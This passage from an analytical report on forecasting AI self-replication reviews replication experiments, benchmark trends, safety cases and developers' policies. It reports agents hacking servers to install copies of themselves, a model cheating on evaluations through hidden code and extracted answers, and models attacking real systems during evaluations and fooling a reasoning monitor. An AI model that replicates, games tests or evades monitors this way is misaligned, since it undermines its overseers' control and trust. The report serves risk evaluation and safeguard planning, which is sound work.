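Speed has the opposite effect. Anthropic estimates from the measured speed of the television boxes that setting up one new host would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma4-26B-A4B. A box that stayed infected for 30 days and spent all that time setting up other hosts, one after another, could make 14 to 26 attempts with Qwen3.5-9B. The population would then grow only if more than about 4 to 7 per cent of attempts produced a copy that could do the same. With Gemma4-26B-A4B, the threshold would be about 10 to 21 per cent. These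 figures exclude the time needed to find and get into each device.

### Which part of the margin each result removes

The tests differ most in what the researchers did for the agent:

| Obstacle | Fudan, 2024 | Palisade, Qwen models | Palisade, Claude and GPT models | Anthropic, GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | No other machine to find | Address supplied | Address supplied | Eight open devices on a small network |
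| Defences | None | One easy flaw and nothing else | One easy flaw and nothing else | Entry point left open |
| Monitoring | None | None | None | None |
| Own weights | At hand | At hand | Not needed, because they installed Qwen | Not needed, because it installed Llama |
| Hardware | Supplied | Supplied on every target | Supplied on every target | Agent ran on a separate server |
| Money | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
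| Persistence | One scenario with a threatened shutdown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The Fudan results rule out any safety margin that depends on a model being unable to set up a copy of itself when it has access to the files and hardware. That argument was already weak by the end of 2024, at least for the two models in the study.

In Palisade's tests, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters broke into a weakly protected server and installed itself in a third of its runs. Anyone who publishes the weights of a comparable model can therefore no longer cite failed installation tasks as evidence of safety. The Claude and GPT runs rule out the same argument for closed models, but only for installing someone else's model. They don't affect any safety margin that rests on the developer's protection of its own weights.

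Anthropic's study weakens but does not eliminate the assumption that a population of copies would need expensive processors. Some agents could run on small devices, but they didn't spread, and the agent that could spread needed a large server.

No column includes a test involving money, so these results do not affect a margin on routes that require opening an account. They also do not affect a margin based on the difficulty of finding suitable machines, evading a security team or keeping copies running for weeks.

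An agent meets the example threshold used earlier if it keeps ten copies running for 30 days on machines it has obtained itself, in at least one attempt in ten. It starts with its own weights, as the Qwen models did. For Qwen3.6-27B, a is about 33 per cent for one copy with one try. To reach one in ten for even a single copy, it would have to get past the remaining obstacles 30 per cent of the time. If it can try many machines, a approaches 1, and 10 per cent would be enough. Any margin it has now depends almost entirely on b, which these tests were not designed to measure.

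The safety margin is smaller if a person is helping the agent, because that person can give it a list of vulnerable servers, much as Palisade gave its agents an address. Palisade's test is therefore more realistic as a test of deliberate misuse than of an agent acting alone. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that several experts worried less about uncontrolled AI than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques.

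### Weak targets and conspicuous transfers

Jamieson O'Reilly's criticism of Palisade's study is about b. Besides his point about the size of the transfers, he objects to the targets. Futurism quotes him as comparing the test environments to "soft jelly", and he expects the results to look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He thinks the research is probably the first demonstration of a model exploiting flaws to copy itself to a new server, but he questions what follows from it, since ordinary malware has been copying itself for decades.

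He is clearly right about weak targets, and Air and colleagues list the same limitations. They have a better answer to his point about transfers. Companies that work with AI move large models between machines all the time, so a transfer of 119 gigabytes may not stand out. The agents also used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so defenders have no single fixed pattern to look for. Each replication took an hour at most, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

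At 45 minutes per attempt, a copy that survived for ten days could make 320 attempts. But the ten-day figure is a median from a 2024 report on intrusions in general, and presumably few of those intruders moved a hundred gigabytes every time they reached a new machine. An evaluator should not use it as the survival time of a replicating agent.

Smaller models, such as Qwen3.6-27B and the even smaller Qwen3.5-9B, weaken O'Reilly's objection further because they take up less space than the 119-gigabyte model. Cheap household devices also weaken it, because no security team is watching them. Centrum.cz describes how a real botnet (a network of hijacked machines) called Kimwolf spread through television boxes like those in Anthropic's study. Some of these boxes left the factory with a connection open, and their owners did not know. Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak, according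 to Tom's Hardware.

Tom's Hardware still expects this kind of replicator to be very easy to detect, because it would have to distribute files of several gigabytes, and devices sharing one model would exchange a lot of traffic. A household may never notice, but an internet provider could. An agent could avoid some of this traffic by downloading weights from a public website or by not installing a model on every device. Neither study tested any of this against people trying to detect the replicator.

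The devices that are easiest to take over are also the least useful to an agent. Anthropic estimates that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, with the combined output of roughly 40 Nvidia H100 processors. Moving from company servers to television boxes raises b, because there are more targets and fewer defenders, but it also lowers a, because only weak models fit and they run very slowly. An evaluator can't combine the 81 per cent from Palisade's test with the poor security of television boxes, because no tested agent has both.

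### Restoring the obstacles one at a time

Evaluators can measure b by repeating an easy test with the obstacles put back one by one. In this invented example, the same agent attempts four versions:

| Version of the test | Success rate | Share of the previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known address, one easy flaw, no defences | 80% | |
| The agent must find the target among 200 machines | 48% | 60% |
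| The machines also have firewalls and limits on repeated requests | 12% | 25% |
| Staff also remove any copy they notice, for 30 days | 3% | 25% |

Each share is the conditional success rate for one obstacle, so multiplying the shares gives b, which is 3.75 per cent here. Most of this agent's margin comes from the defences and the staff, and little from the search for targets. A developer who knew only the first and last rows could not tell which obstacles to worry about. The shares depend on the order in which the testers restore the obstacles, so teams need to agree on an order if they want to compare results.

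Some of these versions are already feasible. Guan and colleagues have tested a worm that had to spread through 33 different machines, although without defences. Replacing emulated devices with real ones in a closed network is affordable, since fifteen real television boxes cost about $825. The test in the last row needs the most resources. It takes a month and requires skilled people to act as defenders, and 100 runs would be expected to produce only three successes. Its result applies only to defenders about as good as those in the test.

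The evaluator can use the easier versions to check the component method. For each version, the evaluator also runs the component tasks under the same conditions, multiplies the success rates and compares the product with the end-to-end result. If the two are close in the first three versions, the product is a more credible estimate for the fourth, which may be too slow or too dangerous to run. If the agent succeeded twice as often as predicted in each of the first three, the evaluator should assume an error at least that large in the fourth. The evaluator may need to allow for an even larger error, since the agent in Højmark and colleagues' study succeeded on the hardest task about thirty times as often as the milestone method had predicted.

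## Estimating the time left before the threshold

Every estimate so far describes an agent at the time of testing. Estimating the time left requires a forecast, so the evaluator gives comparable tests to a series of models, fits a curve to their scores and extends it to the threshold. The resulting date often depends more on what the evaluator plots and how they score it than on the shape of the curve.

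### The RepliBench trend

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded at RepliBench less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

Both figures are averages over 11 of the benchmark's 20 task families, drawn from all four of its main capabilities. AISI gave each model ten attempts at each task and recorded the share that succeeded, so these are single-attempt rates and are not comparable with the pass@10 scores from the original RepliBench study. For example, a model that completes a task in 60 per cent of single attempts has a pass@10 of more than 99.9 per cent on that task.

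AISI warns against reading its report as a forecast, for several reasons. The chart places each model at its original release date, but AISI tested later versions of some models released before 2025, so real progress may have been faster than the chart suggests. AISI often could not fine-tune the models, and it gave them less computation than they could have used, so the scores may all be too low. The tasks are also simpler than the real actions they represent.

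The scores are also old. The newest ones AISI has published appear to be from the third quarter of 2025, before the release of the Claude model that completed Palisade's chain in 81 per cent of runs. Anyone using them in late 2026 has to extrapolate by more than a year just to estimate what current models can do.

### Two curves through two points

Suppose the two scores were exactly 5 and 60 per cent and the models came out in March 2023 and July 2025, 28 months apart. A straight line through these points rises by about 2 percentage points a month and reaches 95 per cent after another 18 months, in January 2027.

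A straight line eventually passes 100 per cent, which no success rate can do. A logistic curve avoids this because it is S-shaped and levels off at both ends. It assumes that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), double at regular intervals:

odds after t months = starting odds × 2^(t/d),

where d is the doubling time in months. A success rate of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19, and 60 per cent means odds of 3 to 2. The odds therefore grew by a factor of 28.5 in 28 months, doubling every 5.8 months. To reach 95 per cent, or 19 to 1, they have to grow by another factor of 12.7. This takes 21 months, until April 2027. If the two models had come out exactly two years apart, the straight line would take 15 months and the logistic curve 18.

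The two curves differ by only three months, but the logistic forecast depends heavily on the first score, which AISI reported only as "less than 5%". If the score was actually 1 per cent, the straight line reaches 95 per cent about a month earlier, and the logistic curve reaches it seven months earlier, in September 2026. The logistic curve shifts more because the odds at 5 per cent are more than five times the odds at 1 per cent, a difference that corresponds to many months of progress on that curve. Evaluators need many attempts to measure a score this low.

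Two points also can't show whether either curve is right, because both curves pass through them exactly. If both scores were exact, each curve would put the best models at about 90 per cent in October 2026, so a new result at that level would fit both. A much lower result could mean that progress had slowed or that some tasks were faulty. METR notes that many benchmarks reach a ceiling when only broken, unfair or mislabelled tasks remain unsolved.

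Some of the rise may also come from better agent software, which evaluators can separate out by running old and new models with the same software.

### Why an average gives the wrong date

A model can average 60 per cent over 11 task families and still score zero on four of them. Even with an average of 95 per cent, it could score as low as 45 per cent on one family.

In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the best models were still weakest at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The date when models can complete the whole chain of replication steps depends mainly on hard steps like these, but the average score combines them with easier ones.

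The next table shows an imaginary series of models attempting a chain of three steps. The odds of success quadruple each year at each of the first two steps, but only about double at the third.

| Date | Renting a server | Installing a copy | Keeping it running | Average | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 50% | 20% | 1% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Now | 80% | 50% | 2% | 44% | 0.8% |
| In one year | 94% | 80% | 4% | 59% | 3.0% |
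| In two years | 98% | 94% | 8% | 67% | 7.1% |
| In three years | Over 99% | 98% | 14% | 71% | 14% |

The chain reaches a threshold of one success in ten after about two and a half years. If the first two steps became perfect tomorrow, the chain would reach the threshold only a few weeks earlier, because the third step alone takes 29 months to reach 10 per cent. The average rose by 20 points in the past year but will rise by only 4 points in the third year ahead, so somebody watching it would see progress slow just as the chain crossed the threshold.

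When an agent has several possible routes, the evaluator needs a date for each. If tⱼ is the date when step j becomes reliable enough, then roughly

date of crossing = the earliest, over all routes, of the latest tⱼ on that route.

A route becomes available once the agent can complete every necessary step, and the estimate is the date the first route becomes available. If identity checks would block the renting route until 2029 but the agent could complete every step in taking over servers by 2027, the estimate is 2027.

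The time left is hardest to estimate for a step that has never succeeded. A logistic curve fitted to the raw scores predicts that the step will never work, because its observed odds are zero and doubling them has no effect. A better method is to start from the upper limit on the success rate and apply the growth rate of a similar step. After 100 failures, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. If its odds doubled every 5.8 months, as they did for the RepliBench average, the rate would reach 10 per cent in about 11 months. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, this would take more than three years. After only ten failures, the upper limit is above 10 per cent, so the evaluator cannot claim any time margin for that step.

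Both dates depend on the assumption that progress is gradual. But an agent may fail a step every time because it lacks one tool, then succeed often once somebody supplies it. Evaluators can look for such cases in the transcripts, but they can't tell from past scores when the agent will get the tool.

End-to-end success also tends to rise late and quickly. Suppose a chain has ten equally difficult steps and the odds of success at each double every 5.8 months. In about a year, the success rate at each step rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the success rate for the whole chain rises from 0.1 to 11 per cent. Over the next 13 months, the rates reach 95 per cent for each step and 60 per cent for the chain. A specialist quoted by Live Science points out that Anthropic's models made a similar jump in Palisade's tests within 12 months. An evaluator who waits for the first few complete successes before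 making a forecast may have only months left.

### Extrapolating time horizons

Another method treats replication as one long task and extends the trend in METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. If the horizon is now H and doubles every d months, it will reach a length L in

d × log₂(L/H) months.

METR has used this method to assess rogue replication. Its reassurance about GPT-5 covered only "incremental" development, by which it meant a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. A conclusion that holds only while capabilities stay below some level can't be used to estimate how long they will stay there. METR later said that, to avoid this circularity, forecasts should depend on inputs such as time or computing power.

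In November 2025, METR therefore made a six-month forecast for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's horizon as 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible horizons for this model and plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models. In each projection, it moved the starting point back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release. As an upper limit, it took the value that 97.5 per cent of the projections stayed below, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought most other ways of doing the calculation would give an upper limit below 20 hours.

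METR judged that an agent with such a horizon would probably still fail more than half the time at jobs that take an expert over 20 hours, such as setting up model-serving software that keeps working when hardware fails. A replicating agent would need to do something very similar to keep its copies running. METR also tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it on two other software projects of this length, and they failed all five attempts at each. METR based its low estimate of the risk on these comparisons and on agents' weaker results in messy real settings.

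The projection is careful, but linking it to replication takes judgment, because METR did not say what horizon would be enough. METR's horizon is also the length of task that an agent completes half the time, and a threshold of one success in ten is much easier to reach. On the newer curve that Ord discusses, with the typical value of κ = 0.6, an agent succeeds 10 per cent of the time at tasks about seven times as long as its 50 per cent horizon. An agent with a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes would then complete one in ten tasks of about 100 hours.

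That figure is uncertain because few tasks in METR's suite are close to this long. But it means METR's reassurance depends mostly on how much worse agents perform on real-world tasks than on benchmarks. It also depends on the trend holding, and METR said it could not rule out a break caused by a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in computing power.

### How cheating changes the GPT-5.6 Sol result

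In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the tasks prohibited. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

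METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column below compares each result with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about seven months earlier.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.5 months |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.5 months |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the suite can measure reliably | About 1 month |

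METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable, so the range became very wide.

Scoring mattered much less for the earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR found 14 cases of cheating in 385 of the model's runs, and counting them as successes raised its horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice multiplies the horizon by at least 24. If horizons double every four months, a 24-fold increase is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress.

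Evaluators forecasting replication should sort cheating by whether the shortcut exists only in the test. A model that copies an answer from hidden source code has not shown that it can do the task, and there would be no hidden answer to copy in the real world. But a replicating agent doesn't have to follow a tester's rules. If it gets a copy running by a prohibited method that would also work outside the test, the attempt should count as a success.

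METR concluded, partly from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. This is a reasonable way to judge one model when its own test results are unclear. However, an evaluator should not then use that model as independent evidence that the trend has held, because the trend helped determine the conclusion.

The uncertainty carries over to any date. Take two possible requirements for replication, 40 hours and 160 hours of skilled work, or roughly a week and a month. METR's research has suggested doubling times of both four and seven months:

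| Horizon in June 2026 | Doubling time | Time until 40 hours | Time until 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 4 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| 11.3 hours | 7 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 71 hours | 4 months | Already passed | 5 months |
| 71 hours | 7 months | Already passed | 8 months |

The possible dates for the longer task range from November 2026 to September 2028, and much of that spread comes from the choice of scoring rule. Each date is for when an agent would succeed half the time on software tasks, with no defender trying to stop it.

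### Anthropic's projection for small models

Anthropic's forecast is much more precise. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year, assuming the models kept improving at their historical rate. They added that small replicators carrying their own weights might become possible soon afterwards.

News accounts did not clearly separate the two stages. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that the small models themselves would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* was closer to the original because it described a model reaching the required capability and added that broad autonomous spread was not imminent.

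The projection depends on a target level, the present level of small models, and a rate of improvement. The target, GLM-5.2's level, could be too high or too low. That level is sufficient for the test, but a somewhat weaker model might also have passed, in which case small models need to improve less. On the other hand, the open entry point made this test much easier than spreading in the real world, which may require a higher level.

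The rate of improvement depends on which ability is measured. AISI found that open models took about four months to catch up with closed ones on a general index of intelligence, but up to eight months on METR's time horizons. AISI suggests that developers who trail the leaders may concentrate on popular benchmarks, or that open models may be especially weak at long agent tasks. A similar difference could affect small models, whose weakness is in putting the steps together. A curve fitted to a general index could therefore be months too early in predicting when a small model will complete the same chain as GLM-5.2.

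Anthropic published its projection 11 weeks before the projected date, the end of 2026. If the projection used the index, and catching up on long agent tasks takes twice as long as catching up on the index, the date moves to the middle of March 2027. This correction is speculative, but a delay of 11 weeks would matter little to somebody deciding whether to secure millions of devices.

Slow hardware could further delay a working replicator. The television boxes in the experiment were very slow, and a more capable model of the same size would not run any faster on them. In November, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) still described the danger as theoretical and quoted Anthropic as saying that the floor and the ceiling do not yet cross. The floor is presumably the weakest model that can replicate, and the ceiling the strongest model such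 devices can run.

The projection is plausible as a date for a small model to pass Anthropic's simplified test, but weak as a date for an outbreak. Anyone with the test setup can easily check the projection in January 2027 by giving the best model of 30 billion parameters or fewer the same eight devices, without help from a larger model, and counting the successes. The check should include many more than five trials.

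### Checking a forecast against results

Forecasters can backtest their methods by hiding the most recent results, predicting them from the older ones, and comparing the predictions with the hidden results.

A backtest can expose a wrong curve. Suppose the RepliBench average had followed the logistic curve exactly. It would have been 22 per cent in May 2024, halfway through the 28 months. A forecaster who drew a straight line through 5 and 22 per cent would have predicted 39 per cent for July 2025, when the true figure was 60 per cent. The forecaster could then widen later forecasts to reflect the error of about 21 points. A backtest requires results from at least three dates, and more would be better.

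A newer measurement allows a limited check of METR's projections. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2.7 hours, a four-month doubling time predicts a horizon of about 9.6 hours in late June 2026, and a seven-month doubling time predicts 5.6 hours. METR's usual scoring gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40 hours. The faster rate came closer, but both predictions fall within that range. If METR discards the attempts in which the model cheated, the range starts at 13 hours and excludes both predictions. METR had also moved to a later version of its task suite, so part of any difference may come from the tasks.

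The upper limit of 13 hours 25 minutes is harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours is below it, even two months after the date the limit applied to, but the other two scores are far above it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR measured "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had projected only OpenAI's models, so this does not contradict its projection, but the limit would have been too low for an evaluator who applied it to all developers.

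METR also described Mythos Preview as being at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, so this suite can't be used to tell how far past 20 hours a model is. Before relying on a forecast, evaluators should check that their tests will still work at the predicted level. Otherwise, they may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

One successful backtest also can't show that a method will handle a sudden change, because the period tested may not have included one. When METR made its forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had been publishing projections for only about eight months, and it warned that the trend might be less informative than hoped.

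### From step rates to a range of dates

To estimate a date, an evaluator should start with the routes to the chosen threshold and the weak steps on each. For every weak step, they need success rates from several models released over at least a year, measured with the same tasks, number of attempts and agent software. If the software has improved, they should rerun the older models with the new version. They then fit a logistic curve to each step's success rates over time and multiply the predicted rates along each route. The estimate is the first date when one of these products reaches the threshold.

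The same calculation has to be repeated with other reasonable assumptions, because a single curve leaves out most of the uncertainty. If the 2 per cent success rate at the last step of the imaginary three-step chain comes from 2 successes in 100 attempts, the 95 per cent range for the true rate is about 0.2 to 7 per cent. The slow growth at that step is also doubtful, since an increase from 1 success to 2 could easily be chance, and the odds of success there may be growing as fast as at the other two steps.

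| Present success rate at the last step | Yearly growth in its odds | Time until the chain reaches one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Fourfold | 8 months |
| 7% | Double | 12 months |
| 2% | Fourfold | 16 months |
| 2% | Double | 30 months |
| 0.2% | Double | About 5 and a half years |

The original forecast of 30 months is only one point in a range from 8 months to more than five years. More attempts at the last step would narrow this range faster than any improvement in curve fitting.

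The evaluator next corrects for delays. If the tests are four months old, the remaining time is four months shorter. If the developer may already have a better unreleased model, METR's 60-day allowance removes another two months. If the threshold concerns open models and the evaluator has data only on closed ones, the evaluator could add the four to eight months by which AISI estimated that open models lag behind, though this lag may change. With the first two corrections, the range for the imaginary chain becomes two months to about five years.

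A time horizon is a useful cross-check. If skilled people need 60 hours for the whole chain, and the horizon method predicts a crossing in six months while the step rates predict one in 24 months, the evaluator should look for the reason rather than average the two dates. The chain may contain a step that software tasks don't test, such as avoiding a security team, in which case the later date may be right. The agent may also have a route that the evaluator missed, in which case the earlier date is safer to assume.

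The published forecast should include the assumptions and the events that would cancel it. For the imaginary chain, it might read:

*On the rented-server route, the developer's best model will first complete the chain in one attempt in ten between 2 months and 5 years from now, with a central estimate of two years. This assumes that the odds at each step keep growing at rates between those measured at the slowest and fastest steps, that no other route opens first, and that the steps are independent. The forecast lapses if a new tool or training method raises the success rate at the last step above 7 per cent, or if nobody repeats the tests within two months.*

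## Using the estimate to decide on safeguards

A developer can't decide whether to release a model or which safeguards to install first from a range of two months to five years alone. The developer also has to state what the estimate is supposed to prove and how long that conclusion will hold. Safety cases are the usual format for this.

### From a margin to a safety case

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers keep these written arguments current from the start of development until they take the system out of service. *Safety cases for frontier AI* divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, which states the conditions under which the case holds.

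*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents, as a proof of concept, a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer identifies risk models (accounts of how the system could lead to harm), derives proxy tasks from them, defines the settings in which to run the tasks, and connects the results to the safety claim. The template uses the Claims Arguments Evidence notation, which requires a stated reason why each piece of evidence supports the claim above it. For replication, the routes through the fault tree would serve as risk models and the component tasks as proxy tasks. The settings would include the agent software, the token budget and any extra training.

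A replication case also needs an explicit threshold and an expiry date. This one is invented:

| Part | Entry | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On the developer's own servers, the model cannot reach the threshold, even if a user tells it to | The developer publishes the weights or lets customers train the model |
| Threshold | Ten copies running for 30 days on machines the agent has obtained itself, in at least one attempt in ten | Evidence that a smaller population can do serious damage |
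| Evidence | After three weeks of elicitation, the chain succeeds in an estimated 0.5 per cent of attempts, and at most 2 per cent | Four successes in 36 end-to-end runs |
| Assumptions | The two known routes are the only practical ones, the weights are secure, and the model did not fail on purpose | A third route, a theft, or a large gain after training on one demonstration |
| Expiry | Three months after the tests, or earlier if anything in the right-hand column happens | |

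Developers already use parts of this approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it accepts a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a new assessment if a change such as releasing the weights or allowing fine-tuning makes the existing report inapplicable. Neither rule sets an expiry date. A justification that lapses only when a particular event occurs also needs one, because it can stay in force for years if nobody is watching for that event.

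### When to test again

The expiry date depends on how long the developer can afford to wait. Let L be the lower estimate of the time until a model crosses the threshold, T the time until the next test, and S the time needed to install safeguards. Waiting for the next test is acceptable only if

L > T + S.

If the next test, at time T, shows that safeguards are needed, installing them will take a further time S. Installation must therefore finish, at T + S, before the earliest plausible date for crossing the threshold.

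Suppose the lower estimate is nine months, the developer tests every three months, and the safeguards take five months to install. The developer can wait until the next test to start installing them. If the forecast date hasn't changed by then, six months will remain, and installation can finish in month eight, a month before the earliest forecast crossing.

If the lower estimate is only six months at the outset, a developer that waits for the next test will again finish in month eight, two months too late. To finish in time, it must either start immediately, which leaves a month to spare, or cut the installation time to under three months, for example by designing the safeguards and buying the equipment in advance. Testing every month instead of every three would not be enough, because waiting one month and then installing for five would take the full six, leaving no margin.

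Delays can easily use up the spare month in the first example. If evaluators take six weeks to run the tests and read the transcripts, installation starts in month four and a half and finishes in month nine and a half. The tests themselves can also be late. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it completed one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing elicitation and lowering its quality. This is a good reason, but with a six-month interval and five months of installation, the lower estimate has to exceed 11 months.

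Under a related rule in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is fast enough to use up its safety buffer, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. The definition of an alert threshold covers T but does not mention S, so an alert could in principle arrive on time and still leave too little time to install safeguards.

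A developer may get very little warning that its safety margin is gone. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that evaluations from the previous few days had led it to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of research workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and neither the attack nor the Astra evaluations were a test of replication. Still, the case shows that a developer has to stop the work if the margin is gone before the safeguards are ready, and wait until they are.

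The same applies to the hypothetical three-step chain with a range of two months to five years. Two months is less than the five months needed to install the safeguards, so no testing schedule can satisfy the rule. The developer has to start installing them now and restrict the model in the meantime.

If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot add safeguards to copies that other people already hold, so S has no finite value. No lower estimate is then long enough to justify planning to add safeguards later.

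### Safeguards that depend on inability

The rule assumes that the safeguards will still work once the model has crossed the threshold, but many will not. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists several claims that a developer might make about a model with bad intentions. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", meaning that the model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself. This claim becomes false when the model improves. Another is "System Architecture", meaning that the system prevents the harm by giving the model no channel through which to act, or no way to persist for long enough. This can remain true of a very capable model.

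A developer that relies on a model's inability to replicate, instead of installing safeguards, has no safeguard whose failure would reveal that the model has become able to. For example, an agent on a research server might never have copied itself elsewhere only because it cannot set up the software that runs a model, even though the server has always allowed the transfer. If a better tool then raised the agent's success rate at that step from zero to 60 per cent, the server's settings, its access logs and the written safety case would all look the same as the day before. The developer would find out when it next tested the agent or when the agent first copied itself.

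To sort safeguards into the two kinds, the developer can assume that the agent succeeds at every step of the chain that depends on its own skill, and ask what would still stop it. Running the agent on a machine with no physical connection to the internet would stop it, and so would storing the weights on hardware that its processes cannot read. An instruction not to copy itself would not stop it, and neither would an identity check that it has so far failed to pass.

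Network restrictions alone do not prevent a model from running copies of itself inside the company. The developer also has to control which processes can read the weights and start new copies.

Few real safeguards are completely independent of an agent's capability. A firewall stops an agent only until the agent finds a flaw in it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, OpenAI's models reached the internet in the Hugging Face incident by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The same barrier might have held indefinitely against a weaker model. OpenAI says it has since designed its controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. An agent would need at least two separate successes, which adds some margin, but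 the barrier still depends on the agent's capability.

Monitoring works as long as the monitor can recognise what the agent is doing, which may be harder with a more capable agent. Google DeepMind's framework has a level for this problem, reached when a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

### The evaluation incidents of 2026

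Restricted network access is more practical to verify than a model's inability to replicate, because staff can check it in minutes by trying to reach an outside address, though this only helps if someone does the check. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, all of which an outside partner had built. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

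Nobody noticed the incidents at the time, although each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found three of them in July, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The open connection had therefore gone unrecognised for about seven months. Axios reports that two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity either. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

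The models did not have to break out of their environments, which already had an open internet connection. Axios corrected its story on this point, attributing the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents show that a developer can wrongly assume for months that an environment has no internet access, and tell the model the same in its instructions. They are not evidence that isolation fails against capable models.

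Without isolation, the remaining protection was the models' own restraint, which was unreliable. One model stopped its attack when it realised the systems were real, but it continued in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in the same transcript. Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, but new monitors designed to review the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

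Replication tests are open to the same mistake. An evaluator who gives an agent a copy of its weights and tells it to spread is relying on the test network being isolated. If the network is open, the test releases the agent. The evaluator should try to reach the internet from inside the environment before every run, repeat the attempt automatically throughout, and stop the run if any attempt succeeds. A safety case should use the dated record of these attempts as its evidence of isolation, rather than a description of the intended network configuration.

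### Replication in the developers' current policies

A narrow margin leads to action only if a rule requires it. Air and colleagues reported that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer use autonomous replication to trigger safeguards, and the companies' documents confirm this.

| Developer | Earlier policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A threshold that triggered stricter safeguards (2023), then a checkpoint that triggered more testing (2024) | No threshold for replication |
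| OpenAI | Part of a category called Model Autonomy | A research category, with no safeguards attached to it |
| Google DeepMind | Autonomy was one of the risk domains (2024) | No level for replication |

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the 2024 change. Anthropic had adopted the original threshold to have some trigger while it learned more about the threats. It later decided that replication at the level it had first considered did not require the stricter safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for high-stakes sabotage and for automated research. Anthropic's summaries of the three later revisions, up to version 3.3 in May, mention no change on replication.

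*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, criticized the policy for mentioning replication only in a parenthetical note and for omitting models that steal their own weights. It also objected that Anthropic had narrowed "containment" to "security", which covers theft by people. The sabotage threshold answers part of this criticism because it concerns AI systems that act against their developer. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen, and accepts that the argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". The policy therefore still has a place for inability arguments, but they now address sabotage instead of replication.

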